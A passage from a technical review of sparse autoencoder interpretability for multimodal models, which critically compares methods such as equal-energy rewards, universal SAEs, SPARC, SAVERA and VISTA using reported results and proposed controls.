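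The training method does not enforce the assumption directly. It rewards the SAE when an image and its caption have similar latent activations:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}-\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\mathbf{z}^{\text{img}},\mathbf{z}^{\text{text}})\big]$$

The reward is a stronger condition than the assumption, because identical activations for every pair would make the energies equal, but the energies can be equal without the activations matching. Unlike the assumption, the reward also depends on which caption belongs to which image.

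The reward had almost no effect when its weight $\beta$ was below about $10^{-4}$, and when $\beta$ was above $10^{-3}$ the SAE always learned some latents that were active on every input. Such latents increase the reward by making every image's activations more similar to every caption's, but they don't represent any concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest $\beta$ that lowered explained variance by less than 5 percentage points, and found no such latents at that setting.

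They then checked on artificial data whether the reward creates shared latents that shouldn't exist. Each artificial "image" combined one image-only direction with 19 directions for concepts that its "caption" also contained. The image and caption directions for each shared concept were noticeably different in one version of the data and almost identical in the other. The table gives the earth mover's distance between the learned and true directions (lower is better) and how well the latents' activations matched the true ones (1 is perfect).

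| True directions | SAE | Distance | Activation match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | Rewarded | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Almost identical | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Almost identical | Rewarded | 0.184 | 0.52 |

The ordinary SAE learned spurious unimodal latents when the image and text directions were almost identical, so an SAE can split a concept that the data represent with one direction. The reward did not hurt when the directions differed. However, an activation match of 0.52 is still far from perfect, and the experiment covers only two degrees of similarity.

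Ordinary SAEs don't always fail this way. Lee and colleagues also built artificial data with identical directions in both modalities, and an ordinary TopK SAE trained on both modalities reconstructed the embeddings and recovered the directions better than two separate SAEs. The SAE in the other experiment may have failed because it used matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, or because image-only and text-only directions were present in every sample.

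Results on real embeddings also suggest that the split depends on the type of SAE. For the smaller CLIP model, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a ratio of shared to unimodal alignment of 0.33 in a matching-pursuit SAE without the reward and 4.2 with it. Without the reward, the ratio was 0.97 in a BatchTopK SAE and 1.98 in a TopK SAE of the same size. It rose to 2.71 in a wider BatchTopK SAE with 50 active latents instead of 20, about the same as in the rewarded SAE at those settings (2.69).

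These ratios all describe the same CLIP model, yet they vary eightfold without any reward. This is the best evidence that the SAE is responsible for a good part of the split. The reward raised the ratio by more than a factor of ten only in the smaller CLIP. In the other five models the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe a more than tenfold rise across models in their summary.

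### Removing the unimodal latents

If shared latents carry everything that images and captions have in common, deleting the other latents should preserve that common information. Dhimoïla and colleagues encode each embedding with the rewarded SAE, set the unimodal latents to zero, and decode what remains. They use a generous definition of shared, or bimodal, latents: those that get between 5% and 95% of their energy from images.

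This almost eliminated the difference between the average image and the average caption. In the smaller CLIP model, its length fell from 0.72 to 0.04. The images and captions also became harder to tell apart by another measure, as the earth mover's distance between the two sets fell from 0.68 to 0.36. Across all six models, it fell by 25% to 48%.

Subtracting each modality's mean is a much simpler way to close the gap between the averages. The table compares the two methods on embeddings from LAION by recall, the percentage of images and captions whose correct match ranks first out of 256.

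| Model | All latents | Unimodal latents removed | Means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.2 | 76.0 | 89.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.2 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| SigLIP | 90.7 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Dhimoïla and colleagues claim that removing unimodal latents closes the gap without harming performance. That is fair for the larger OpenCLIP model on these data, but the smaller CLIP lost 12 points. On COCO, recall fell by 3 to 10 points in all six models. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed less, by −1 to +2 points. Subtracting the means preserved more recall than removing latents did in every model, on both LAION and COCO.

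Subtracting the means has such a similar effect because the most active unimodal latents act as a bias. In one dictionary, the strongest text-only latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with each other, were never active together, and in total were active on 46% of inputs. If half the inputs were captions, nearly every caption activated one of these near-copies, which added almost the same vector each time. We therefore learn little about surfboards or any other concept by removing them.

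Subtracting the means left the earth mover's distance for the smaller CLIP at 0.69, so images and captions must differ by more than a constant offset. The removal test adds that some of this difference lies in the unimodal latents. We would expect that if photographs have properties that captions rarely mention, such as bad cropping, even if a concept they share, such as a surfboard, doesn't have separate directions for images and text.

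### Evidence for two directions

Lee and colleagues found that matching image and text latents point in different directions, which is the most direct evidence that the split comes from CLIP itself. The two latents for baseball, for example, have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. They found the same pattern in larger versions of all four models they studied.

They also prove that such differences would produce a split if an input hardly ever contains more than one concept and the SAE has at least two latents per concept. With fewer latents, some directions have to share a latent, and the SAE tends to group those with the smallest angles between them. These may be the two directions for surfboards, or directions for different concepts.

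The argument implies that wider dictionaries should split more. Kaushik and colleagues' results fit this loosely. With 32 active latents, their ordinary SAE's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 33.5% to 29.5% as the expansion factor rose from 4 to 16. But accuracy also fell with masked group-sparse training, from 38.1% to 36.1%, so splitting may not be the only cause.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if the average similarity between images and their captions is below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. This argument is weaker because the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same amounts. Real captions leave things out, and this alone would lower the similarity even if every concept had a single direction.

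Their solution is to keep the two SAEs separate and match the latents afterwards. An algorithm pairs each image latent with one text latent to maximize the total correlation between their activations on matching inputs. Each text latent then takes its partner's index, but its direction doesn't change. Every live latent gets a partner, even if the correlation is low, so a pair doesn't necessarily represent a shared concept.

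They compared this with both reward methods, using the same total number of parameters. The table shows the percentage of COCO images for which the correct caption ranks first when the ranking uses only latent activations.

| Model | Ordinary SAE | Equal-energy reward | Group-sparse | Separate, then matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 16.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 21.0 |
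| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 22.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 27.4 |

Matching more than doubles the ordinary SAE's score in the smaller models, but in the larger OpenCLIP model the difference is less than the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues report that a concept's image and text directions still differ in the larger models. If so, an ordinary SAE can learn latents that work about as well across modalities as matched ones, even when the two directions differ.

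The ranking also depends on the task. For zero-shot classification on ImageNet, group-sparse training scored highest in all four models. In both larger models, the matched SAEs did worse than an ordinary one. The equal-energy reward made little difference anywhere, but Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE, and Dhimoïla and colleagues had designed it for matching pursuit.

The reconstruction errors give some support to the idea that shared latents are a compromise. On the smaller CLIP, group-sparse training raised the squared error on COCO from 0.090 to 0.105, while separate SAEs had an error of 0.089. Part of that increase may come from shrinkage, because the group-sparse term also penalises large activations, as an L1 penalty does. The equal-energy reward usually raised the error less. In the experiments of Dhimoïla and colleagues, the increase was 16% for the smaller CLIP and less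 than 5% for the other models. But they had chosen $\beta$ to limit this increase, so the small increases are not independent evidence that the directions were the same.

### What a reward for sharing can prove

An SAE that earns a reward for shared latents will usually learn more of them, whether or not CLIP shared the concepts to begin with. Lee and colleagues work this out for a simplified SAE and a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. When the SAE gets a reward of weight $\lambda$ for activating the same latent on both, the best solution keeps two latents as long as

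$$\lambda<\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

Above that threshold, a single latent halfway between the two directions does better. For baseball, with $\rho=0.58$, the threshold is 0.53. For two directions that are nearly unrelated, with $\rho=0.1$, it is 1.64. A strong enough reward will therefore merge any two directions with a positive similarity if they tend to be active on the same pairs. It could merge grass in photographs with baseball in captions. (The numbers are not comparable with $\beta$, because the simplified reward is not scaled in the same way.)

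When training rewards a dictionary for sharing latents between images and text, the number of shared latents is poor evidence about CLIP, and their performance on new tasks is better evidence. Group-sparse training did not use ImageNet's class names or photographs, and merging unrelated concepts would be unlikely to improve zero-shot classification on them.

To test how much of the sharing between modalities the reward creates, one could train the same group-sparse SAE on shuffled pairs, giving each image another image's caption, and then test it on correct pairs. Kaushik and colleagues do not report this control. If the shuffled version had as many latents active on both modalities, the count would reflect only the reward. If its latents also did as well on zero-shot classification, the method would provide no evidence of sharing, though this seems unlikely.

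Shuffling would not settle whether CLIP has one direction per concept or two similar ones, because a latent halfway between two real surfboard directions would also beat the shuffled version. Comparing two SAEs trained only on images would help. If their matched latents for baseball also had a similarity of about 0.6, the difference between the image and text directions for baseball would be mostly noise from training. If the similarity were close to 1, CLIP would have two directions for baseball.

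The answer may depend on how common the concept is. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that SAEs trained with different seeds consistently recover the high-energy latents, while the rest of the dictionary varies. So when image and text directions differ greatly, training noise is a less likely explanation for high-energy latents than for low-energy ones.

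## Can one dictionary describe several models?

CLIP places images and captions in one joint space, so a single SAE can at least take both as input. Separate models such as DINOv2 and CLIP have no common space. If each has its own SAE, latent 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 500 in the other, because the numbering depends on the random starting weights. The dictionaries may also divide concepts differently, with one latent for dogs in the first and separate latents for muzzles and fur in the second. Researchers can't compare decoder directions directly either, because the two models' vectors have unrelated coordinates and sometimes different numbers of dimensions. They can instead run the same pictures through both models and look for latents that are active on the same ones.

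In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched different vision models for neurons with correlated activations on the same image regions, and called the matches Rosetta neurons. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) object that such searches take too much computation with many models and provide no way to translate one model's activations into another's, so they train one dictionary on all the models together. Group-sparse training also encourages sharing, but within one joint space.

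### How a universal SAE learns

A universal SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, but they all use the same numbered list of latents. Each training step works as follows:

1. Collect every model's activation vectors for the same image patches.
2. Pick one model at random and encode its vectors with TopK.
3. Pass the resulting latent activations through every model's decoder, and add up the reconstruction errors.
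4. Update the encoder and decoder of the model picked in step 2.

If $\mathbf{Z}^{(i)}$ holds the latent activations from model $i$, $\mathbf{A}^{(j)}$ the activation vectors of model $j$, and $\mathbf{D}^{(j)}$ its decoder directions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\|\mathbf{A}^{(j)}-\mathbf{Z}^{(i)}\mathbf{D}^{(j)}\big\|$$

Suppose a patch shows a dog's ear and SigLIP's encoder activates latent 7. Each model's decoder then adds its own direction for latent 7. If DINOv2's direction 7 represents grass, the reconstruction of DINOv2's vector will be poor, and training will push SigLIP's encoder to activate the latent that DINOv2 uses for ears.

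Thasarathan and colleagues trained one dictionary of 6,144 latents on ImageNet patch tokens from the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, which they call ViT. The shared dictionary explained less of the variance than separate SAEs did: 77% versus about 80% for DINOv2, 61% versus about 70% for SigLIP, and 59% versus about 70% for ViT. Latent activations from any one model also explained some of the variance in the others, though this only requires a better prediction than the average vector.

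### How universal are the latents?

Firing entropy measures whether a latent is active equally often in all the models. If $p_i$ is the share of a latent's activations that come from model $i$, then

$$\text{FE}=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

A latent equally active in all three models scores 1, and one active in only one model scores 0. A latent that two models use equally and the third never uses scores $\log 2/\log 3$, or 0.63. The scores had one peak at 1, with more than 1,000 latents, and another near 0.6, probably from latents shared by two models. Few latents scored below 0.2.

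But entropy ignores which patches activate the latent. A latent active on 5,000 dog patches in DINOv2, 5,000 car patches in SigLIP and 5,000 sky patches in ViT would score a perfect 1. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured the co-fire proportion, which is the fraction of patches activating a latent in one model that also activate it in the other two. About 100 latents had a proportion above 0.5. The averages were 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP, so when a typical latent is active on a patch in one model, it is inactive in at least one of the others about two-thirds of the time.

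They also concluded that the most important concepts are the most universal. They measured a latent's importance by its energy, defined here as the squared length of the vector it adds on average, which differs from the definitions above. This energy had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of co-fires, and of 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 co-fires.

However, both quantities depend on how often a latent is active. For example, two latents might be equally strong when active, and each might co-fire on half of the patches where it is active. If one is active on 100,000 patches and the other on 1,000, the first has 100 times as many co-fires and 10,000 times the energy. The correlation would therefore appear even if every latent were equally universal. Correlating energy with the co-fire *proportion* would be a better test.

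To test whether the shared latents also exist in ordinary SAEs, Thasarathan and colleagues trained one on each model and paired its decoder directions with those of the universal SAE. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 for 38% of latents in ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, and for none of the random baseline vectors. Among the 1,000 latents that co-fired most often, the average similarity was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. This is good evidence that many of the shared latents are not just products of joint training.

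Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the unmatched latents are concepts that ordinary training may miss. A simpler explanation is that any two SAEs differ, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found when they retrained one on the same embeddings. Comparing two ordinary SAEs with different seeds would have shown how much of the mismatch came from universal training.

### Latents that only one model uses

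Latents with low entropy may show what is specific to one model. Those active only in DINOv2 include latents for lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, the top faces of boxes and the brims of domes. This fits DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different crops of the same image.

The latents found only in SigLIP include one that activates on both star shapes and the written word "star", and another that activates on both musical instruments and musical notes. All the inputs are images, so the image encoder represents a written word or symbol like the thing it stands for. SigLIP may have learned this from the captions it was trained on.

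SigLIP may still represent vanishing points even if the latent for them is active only in DINOv2. Its representation may be too weak for TopK to select that latent, or SigLIP may use a different one. Training a linear classifier to detect vanishing points from SigLIP's vectors would test this more directly.

### SPARC makes the models use the same latents

The universal SAE's training encourages shared latents across models but doesn't require them. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) require them in *SPARC* and add text. Their three inputs are DINOv2's vector for a whole image, CLIP's image embedding and CLIP's embedding of the caption. They trained on 1.7 million images from the Open Images dataset, with 8,192 latents and $K=64$.

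The method, Global TopK, adds up each latent's pre-activations across the streams and selects the $K$ latents with the highest totals. Every stream then uses those latents, each with its own activation. Take a photograph of a cat on a sofa with a caption that mentions only the sofa, and let $K=1$:

| Latent | DINOv2 | CLIP image | CLIP text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
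| Sofa | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

With ordinary TopK applied to each stream (local TopK), the caption would activate the sofa latent. With Global TopK, it activates the cat latent at 0.5, although the caption doesn't mention a cat.

Using the same latents doesn't guarantee the same meaning, so SPARC also has a cross-reconstruction loss. Each stream's latent activations have to reconstruct the other streams' vectors as well as their own:

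$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_s \text{err}\big(\mathbf{x}^s,D_s(\mathbf{z}^s)\big)+\lambda\sum_{s\ne t}\text{err}\big(\mathbf{x}^t,D_t(\mathbf{z}^s)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^s$ is the vector from stream $s$, $\mathbf{z}^s$ its latent activations and $D_s$ its decoder.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measure agreement by taking the 50 test images that most activate a latent in each stream and counting how many have each human label. To compare two streams, they take the smaller and larger count for each label, then divide the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones, a version of Jaccard similarity. If one stream's images are 40 cats and 10 dogs, and another's are 30 cats and 20 sofas, the score is $30/(40+10+20)=0.43$.

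| Method | Cross-reconstruction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Global TopK (full SPARC) | yes | 0.80 |
| Global TopK | no | 0.73 |
| Local TopK | yes | 0.26 |
| Local TopK | no | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.22 |

Much of the 0.80 comes from how the method selects latents. Global TopK scores 0.73 without any loss that rewards shared meaning. An image can be among a latent's top 50 only if the summed pre-activations selected that latent, so every stream draws its top 50 from the same pool. With these settings, the average live latent's pool contains about 1,000 of the roughly 113,000 test images. Even if two streams ranked the pool quite differently, their labels would tend to match.

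The local versions are more informative about the models themselves. Without cross-reconstruction, nothing connects the three dictionaries, so 0.17 is roughly the agreement expected by chance. Cross-reconstruction raises agreement to 0.26 but also leaves 45% of the latents in CLIP's text stream dead. The averages appear to count dead latents as zero, because this would explain the wide spread of scores for the full version. If so, pairs of live latents agree at about 0.43 with cross-reconstruction and 0.18 without it.

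The comparison with the universal SAE may be unfair. The universal SAE explained only 11% of DINOv2's variance in this setup, compared with 77% in its original setup with patch tokens, so its low agreement could be due to poor training.

### What DINOv2 and CLIP have in common

Reconstructing one model's vectors from another's is a more direct test. In the full version of SPARC, the caption's latent activations explain 41% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors. But SPARC chooses the caption's 64 latents partly using DINOv2, so this figure overstates how well the caption alone can predict those vectors.

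Local TopK doesn't have this problem. With cross-reconstruction, latent activations from DINOv2 alone explained 46% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings and 30% in its caption embeddings. CLIP's own image encoder did only slightly better on the captions, at 34%. This is strong evidence that DINOv2, which never trained on captions, represents much of what captions describe. Predictions of DINOv2's vectors from either CLIP encoder were worse than using the average vector. DINOv2's reconstruction from its own latents was also poor, at 7%, so the failure in the reverse direction may reflect a problem in training rather than missing information in CLIP.

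Some latents correspond closely across all three streams. One is active for cats. Its attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed, highlight the cat in the image for both image encoders and the word "cat" in the caption. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used similar maps to locate named objects in photographs from COCO, a dataset they had not used to train this SAE. They scored the overlap between the highlighted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. DINOv2 with SPARC scored 0.143, compared with 0.157 for CLIP's ordinary image-text similarity. Local TopK still reached 0.129, so this ability mostly doesn't depend on forcing the models to use the same latents.

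Forced sharing has drawbacks. Global TopK lowered the variance explained from 73% to 66% for CLIP's image embeddings and from 87% to 73% for its caption embeddings. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tried to predict 432 human labels from single latents, the full version of SPARC did worse than the other three variants in every stream, though it still beat the universal SAE.

An extension of the method covered ten image and text encoders, including three text encoders trained without images. With Global TopK, the latent activations from each encoder explained some of the variance in every other encoder's vectors. But DINOv2's activations explained only 38% of the variance in its own vectors, down from 69% with three encoders. In a separate test on three vision models, reconstructing Swin's vectors from its own latents was less accurate than using the average vector for every input.

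### A shared encoder between DINOv2 and Vicuna

In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a shared dictionary to build an assistant rather than to compare models. They connect DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna, keep both frozen, and train the connection on captioned images from CC3M.

Both models' vectors pass through small adapters into a single sparse encoder with 16,384 latents. The encoder scales each latent by a gate between 0 and 1 instead of using TopK, and a penalty keeps about 64 gates open on average. A small network then makes the image's latent activations more language-like, and they pass through the shared encoder again. A decoder turns the result into image tokens for Vicuna.

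Two alignment losses apply to this second version. The example-level loss is lower when an image's latent activations are similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. The latent-level loss compares each latent's activations across many examples, so a latent that is strong on certain images should also be strong on their captions. After this training, another module adds a correction based on the user's prompt and the original image latents.

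The table adds these parts one at a time. CIDEr measures how closely the assistant's captions match human ones, and the last column gives the share of captions that mention an object not in the image.

| Connection | CIDEr | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Without a sparse encoder | 0.456 | 18.5% |
| Shared sparse encoder | 0.462 | 17.9% |
| With alignment losses | 0.501 | 13.7% |
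| With the prompt-dependent correction | 0.562 | 9.1% |

The shared encoder contributes very little by itself. Removing it from the complete system has a larger effect and lowers CIDEr to 0.538, but most of the improvement comes from the alignment losses and the correction.

Shen and colleagues also measured agreement on examples they had not used for training. The first column gives the average correlation between a latent's activations on images and on their captions. The second gives the share of images for which the correct caption ranked first.

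| Alignment loss | Correlation | Correct caption first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 13.2% |
| Example-level | 0.20 | 20.5% |
| Latent-level | 0.42 | 16.8% |
| Both | 0.56 | 24.2% |

A shared encoder therefore produces little agreement between individual latents unless it is trained with a loss that rewards agreement. Even the 0.15 is partly due to earlier training, in which the system learned to write captions from image-caption pairs. The language-like version also made some visual information harder to recover. A simple classifier identified spatial relations with 76% accuracy from the original image latents but 66% from the transformed ones.

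### Agreement discovered and agreement imposed

A reward for sharing can make two models look more alike than they are, though it can't produce agreement on new images unless both models contain the relevant information. Each model has its own trained encoder, which can combine many of that model's directions into one latent. For example, a shared cat latent can work for both DINOv2 and CLIP even if DINOv2 represents cats through a dozen separate directions and CLIP through one. The shared latent shows that a linear map can extract "cat" from each model, but not that each model has a single direction for cats.

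Three controls would help separate agreement that the method discovers from agreement that it imposes. Training on shuffled pairs, as with group-sparse training, would measure how much agreement the method creates. Replacing one model with an untrained copy would measure how much agreement comes from the images alone. This matters for universal latents such as "yellow" and "blue", which even random weights might preserve. Finally, researchers could exclude a concept from the joint training and test whether the models still use the same latents for it.

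The table gives the controls in each paper's main experiments.

| Paper | Shuffled pairs | Untrained models | Excluded concepts | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thasarathan and colleagues | no | no | no | textures and faces |
| Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues | no | no | no | COCO |
| Shen and colleagues | only after training | no | no | COCO |

The tests on textures and faces come closest to testing the universal SAE on concepts missing from its training data. It was trained only on ImageNet, but it explained nearly as much of DINOv2's variance on celebrity portraits (75%) as on ImageNet (77%). For ViT, the explained variance fell from 59% on ImageNet to 45% on the portraits. A latent for the lower jaws of animals was also active on human jaws. But ImageNet contains people, so faces were not entirely new to the SAE.

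For 13 concepts, Shen and colleagues used correlations between image and text activations to choose four image latents, then changed those latents and measured how well the resulting vectors matched the concept. Average precision rose by 0.13 with the real associations between latents and fell by 0.04 with shuffled ones. The associations are therefore specific to each concept. But Shen and colleagues did not shuffle the training pairs, and this test can't show whether DINOv2 and Vicuna shared the associations before training.

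## What happens when a text-trained dictionary is applied to image tokens?

SPARC and SAVERA train a dictionary to use the same latents for images and text, so the training itself produces some of the agreement between them. A text-trained dictionary avoids this problem because its SAE learned only from a language model's activations on text. If its latent for dogs is active on the image tokens of a dog, the SAE's training can't have rewarded that. In Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, some latents learned from text were also active on matching images.

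In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) applied text-trained dictionaries to every layer of a small LLaVA-style assistant. They concluded that image tokens at first resemble nothing in the dictionaries, then come to represent ordinary language-model concepts about two-thirds of the way through the network.

### An assistant with a frozen language model

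The assistant connects CLIP ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version of a Google language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. A linear adapter projects CLIP's 256 patch tokens into Gemma's input sequence, before the user's question. Venhoff and colleagues kept CLIP and Gemma frozen and trained the adapter on the captioned images from LLaVA's first training stage, then on LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples.

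LLaVA's second training stage also changes the language model, which would make the results of this test hard to interpret. The model's directions for concepts might move, so that a dictionary made for the original weights no longer fits. The model might also learn new directions just for images. With Gemma frozen, neither can happen, and every change to an image token after the adapter comes from weights that learned from text. Freezing Gemma also let the researchers use Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for all the layers of Gemma 2. (Google trained these on the base model rather than the instruction-following version, which is one reason to compare image tokens with text in the same assistant.)

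The assistant works, but not very well. On POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for the first LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA-1.5. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, it scored 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

The order of the sequence helps rule out the possibility that image tokens pick up concepts from the question. The question comes after the image, and each position in Gemma draws only on earlier positions.

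### The three measures

The first measure is the reconstruction error. For $N$ image tokens, with $\mathbf{V}_l^i$ for the vector of token $i$ at layer $l$, it is

$$E_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\mathbf{V}_l^i-\text{SAE}_l(\mathbf{V}_l^i)\big\|_2^2$$

The second is the fraction of latents active on an average image token, which is the L0 divided by the dictionary size. If 80 of 16,000 latents are active, the fraction is 0.005. Venhoff and colleagues call this "sparsity", although a higher value means a less sparse code. If image tokens activate many more latents than text tokens do, the dictionary probably represents the image tokens poorly.

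The third measure, the match rate, tests whether the active latents match what the image shows. Gemma Scope's latents have written descriptions based on the texts that activate them. At each layer, the researchers took the three latents that activated most strongly on any image token. They gave the three descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether any strongly matched a concept in the image.

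Before choosing the top three, they removed latents active on more than 5% of the image dataset or more than 0.5% of the text used for the descriptions, because very frequent latents tend to be uninterpretable. This may also remove some good latents, such as one that reliably detects people, who appear in far more than 5% of photographs.

Venhoff and colleagues used 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data for the first two measures and 1,000 for the match rate. As a baseline, they wrote a text-only version of each example, with "Consider the following information:" followed by the answer and then the question. This gave Gemma the relevant content of the image in words.

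All three measures converged around layer 18. The error and the fraction of active latents had fallen by then, and the match rate had risen steeply. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are fully mapped onto the language model's concepts around this depth and misaligned in earlier layers.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the words that vector would predict. This only works where vectors already resemble the output, so the logit lens would tend to find that image and text representations align in late layers, even if they had aligned earlier. Gemma Scope has a separate SAE dictionary for every layer, so finding late alignment with it is more informative.

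### Longer vectors have larger errors

The reconstruction error is a squared distance, and Venhoff and colleagues did not divide it by the size of the vectors. If an SAE misses a fraction $u$ of a vector's squared length, the error is

$$E=u\,\|\mathbf{V}\|^2$$

It can therefore change with depth even if $u$ does not. Suppose the SAE misses exactly 20% of every vector at both layers, and the vectors have the following lengths:

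| Layer | Image token length | Text token length | Image error | Text error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 80 |
| 18 | 60 | 50 | 720 | 500 |

The dictionary describes image tokens equally well at layers 5 and 18. The ratio of image error to text error still falls from 25 to 1.4, so the two curves would appear to converge on a graph.

The bias can also go the other way. If image tokens grow from length 50 to 100 while the SAE's unexplained share falls from 50% to 20%, the error rises from 1,250 to 2,000 despite the improvement. So the fall in error at layer 18 might overstate or understate the change.

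In *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the next generation of Gemma models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that the lengths of raw activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer, so they rescale the vectors during training. A tenfold difference in length makes a hundredfold difference in squared error.

Comparing image tokens with text tokens at the same layer removes the part of this effect that both share. If image tokens have longer vectors than text tokens, as Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found for LLaVA-type assistants in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, the comparison doesn't correct for that difference.

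The fraction of active latents has a similar problem. Gemma Scope mostly uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active only if its pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 4 and the pre-activation is 3, the latent is inactive. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction would raise the pre-activation to about 6 and activate the latent. Image tokens with long vectors can therefore activate too many latents even if they point in directions that are common in text. The first two measures may converge at the same layer simply because both depend on length, so they are not independent evidence.

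Two easy remedies are to report the fraction of variance unexplained and to rescale each image token to the typical length of a text token at its layer before applying the SAE. If image tokens still had a high error and too many active latents in the early layers, the mismatch would be in their directions.

Some evidence points to a mismatch in direction. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) continued training text dictionaries on the activations of three assistants. In early layers, training on image tokens turned the decoder directions further from where they started than training on text tokens did. But part of this difference could come from the greater length of image-token vectors, which produces larger training errors and so larger updates.

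### What a poor reconstruction means

Even a normalised error would only measure how well the dictionary describes image tokens, not how well Gemma can use them. Suppose every image token contains a fixed vector of length 10 that never occurs in text, and a token for a dog adds 3 units along the dictionary's dog direction, at right angles to the fixed vector. If the SAE reconstructs the dog part perfectly and the fixed vector not at all, it misses $100/(100+9)$, or 92%, of the token's squared length. Yet the dog latent has the right activation, and later layers that respond to the dog direction can still do so normally.

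A low error can be just as misleading. If the SAE reconstructed the fixed vector but missed the dog, it would leave only 8% unexplained and lose everything specific to the image.

The average error also includes many tokens that may contribute little to the model's answers. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens were nearly the same for every image. Most of these were "dead" tokens, which lie far from word embeddings and receive little attention. Deleting the dead tokens raised the model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. The dead tokens formed in the last layers of CLIP, so Venhoff and colleagues' assistant probably has them too. If 40% of the tokens had an error of 9,000 and the rest 1,000, the average would be 4,200, more than four times the error on the tokens that matter.

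In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test by checking whether an assistant can answer questions about images when its image tokens never fit the dictionary. They repeated the experiment of Venhoff and colleagues with three frozen language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B) and three frozen image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image), using the same three measures, including the unnormalised error.

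In both Gemma models, image tokens again aligned only near the end of the network, but in LLaMA they never aligned. The error and the number of active latents stayed high at every LLaMA layer, and the match rate stayed low. Late alignment therefore doesn't occur in all assistants built this way.

The LLaMA-based assistants could still answer questions about images. On GQA, they scored between 39.6% and 41.3%, depending on the encoder, while those based on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B scored between 40.5% and 43.5%. An assistant can evidently use image tokens that its text dictionary describes badly. However, assistants based on Gemma-2-9B, which is about the same size as the LLaMA model, scored 5 to 8 points higher than the LLaMA ones, so the mismatch may lower performance.

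### Training the adapter to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues then made alignment part of the training. Their method, VISTA, adds the SAE's reconstruction error on image tokens to the usual loss for predicting the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\|\text{SAE}_l(\mathbf{e}^l)-\mathbf{e}^l\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{e}^l$ is an image token at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the loss applies, in this case the first five. The language model, the image encoder and the SAEs stay frozen, so the adapter must learn a projection that the text dictionaries can reconstruct.

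With this loss, image tokens had about the same error and number of active latents as text tokens from the first layer onwards, in both LLaMA and Gemma. This is partly expected, because the training minimised the same error that the researchers measured. The adapter could also lower the error by shrinking the image token vectors. Shrinking a vector from length 100 to 20 cuts its squared error from 2,000 to 80 if the SAE misses 20% of the squared length both times.

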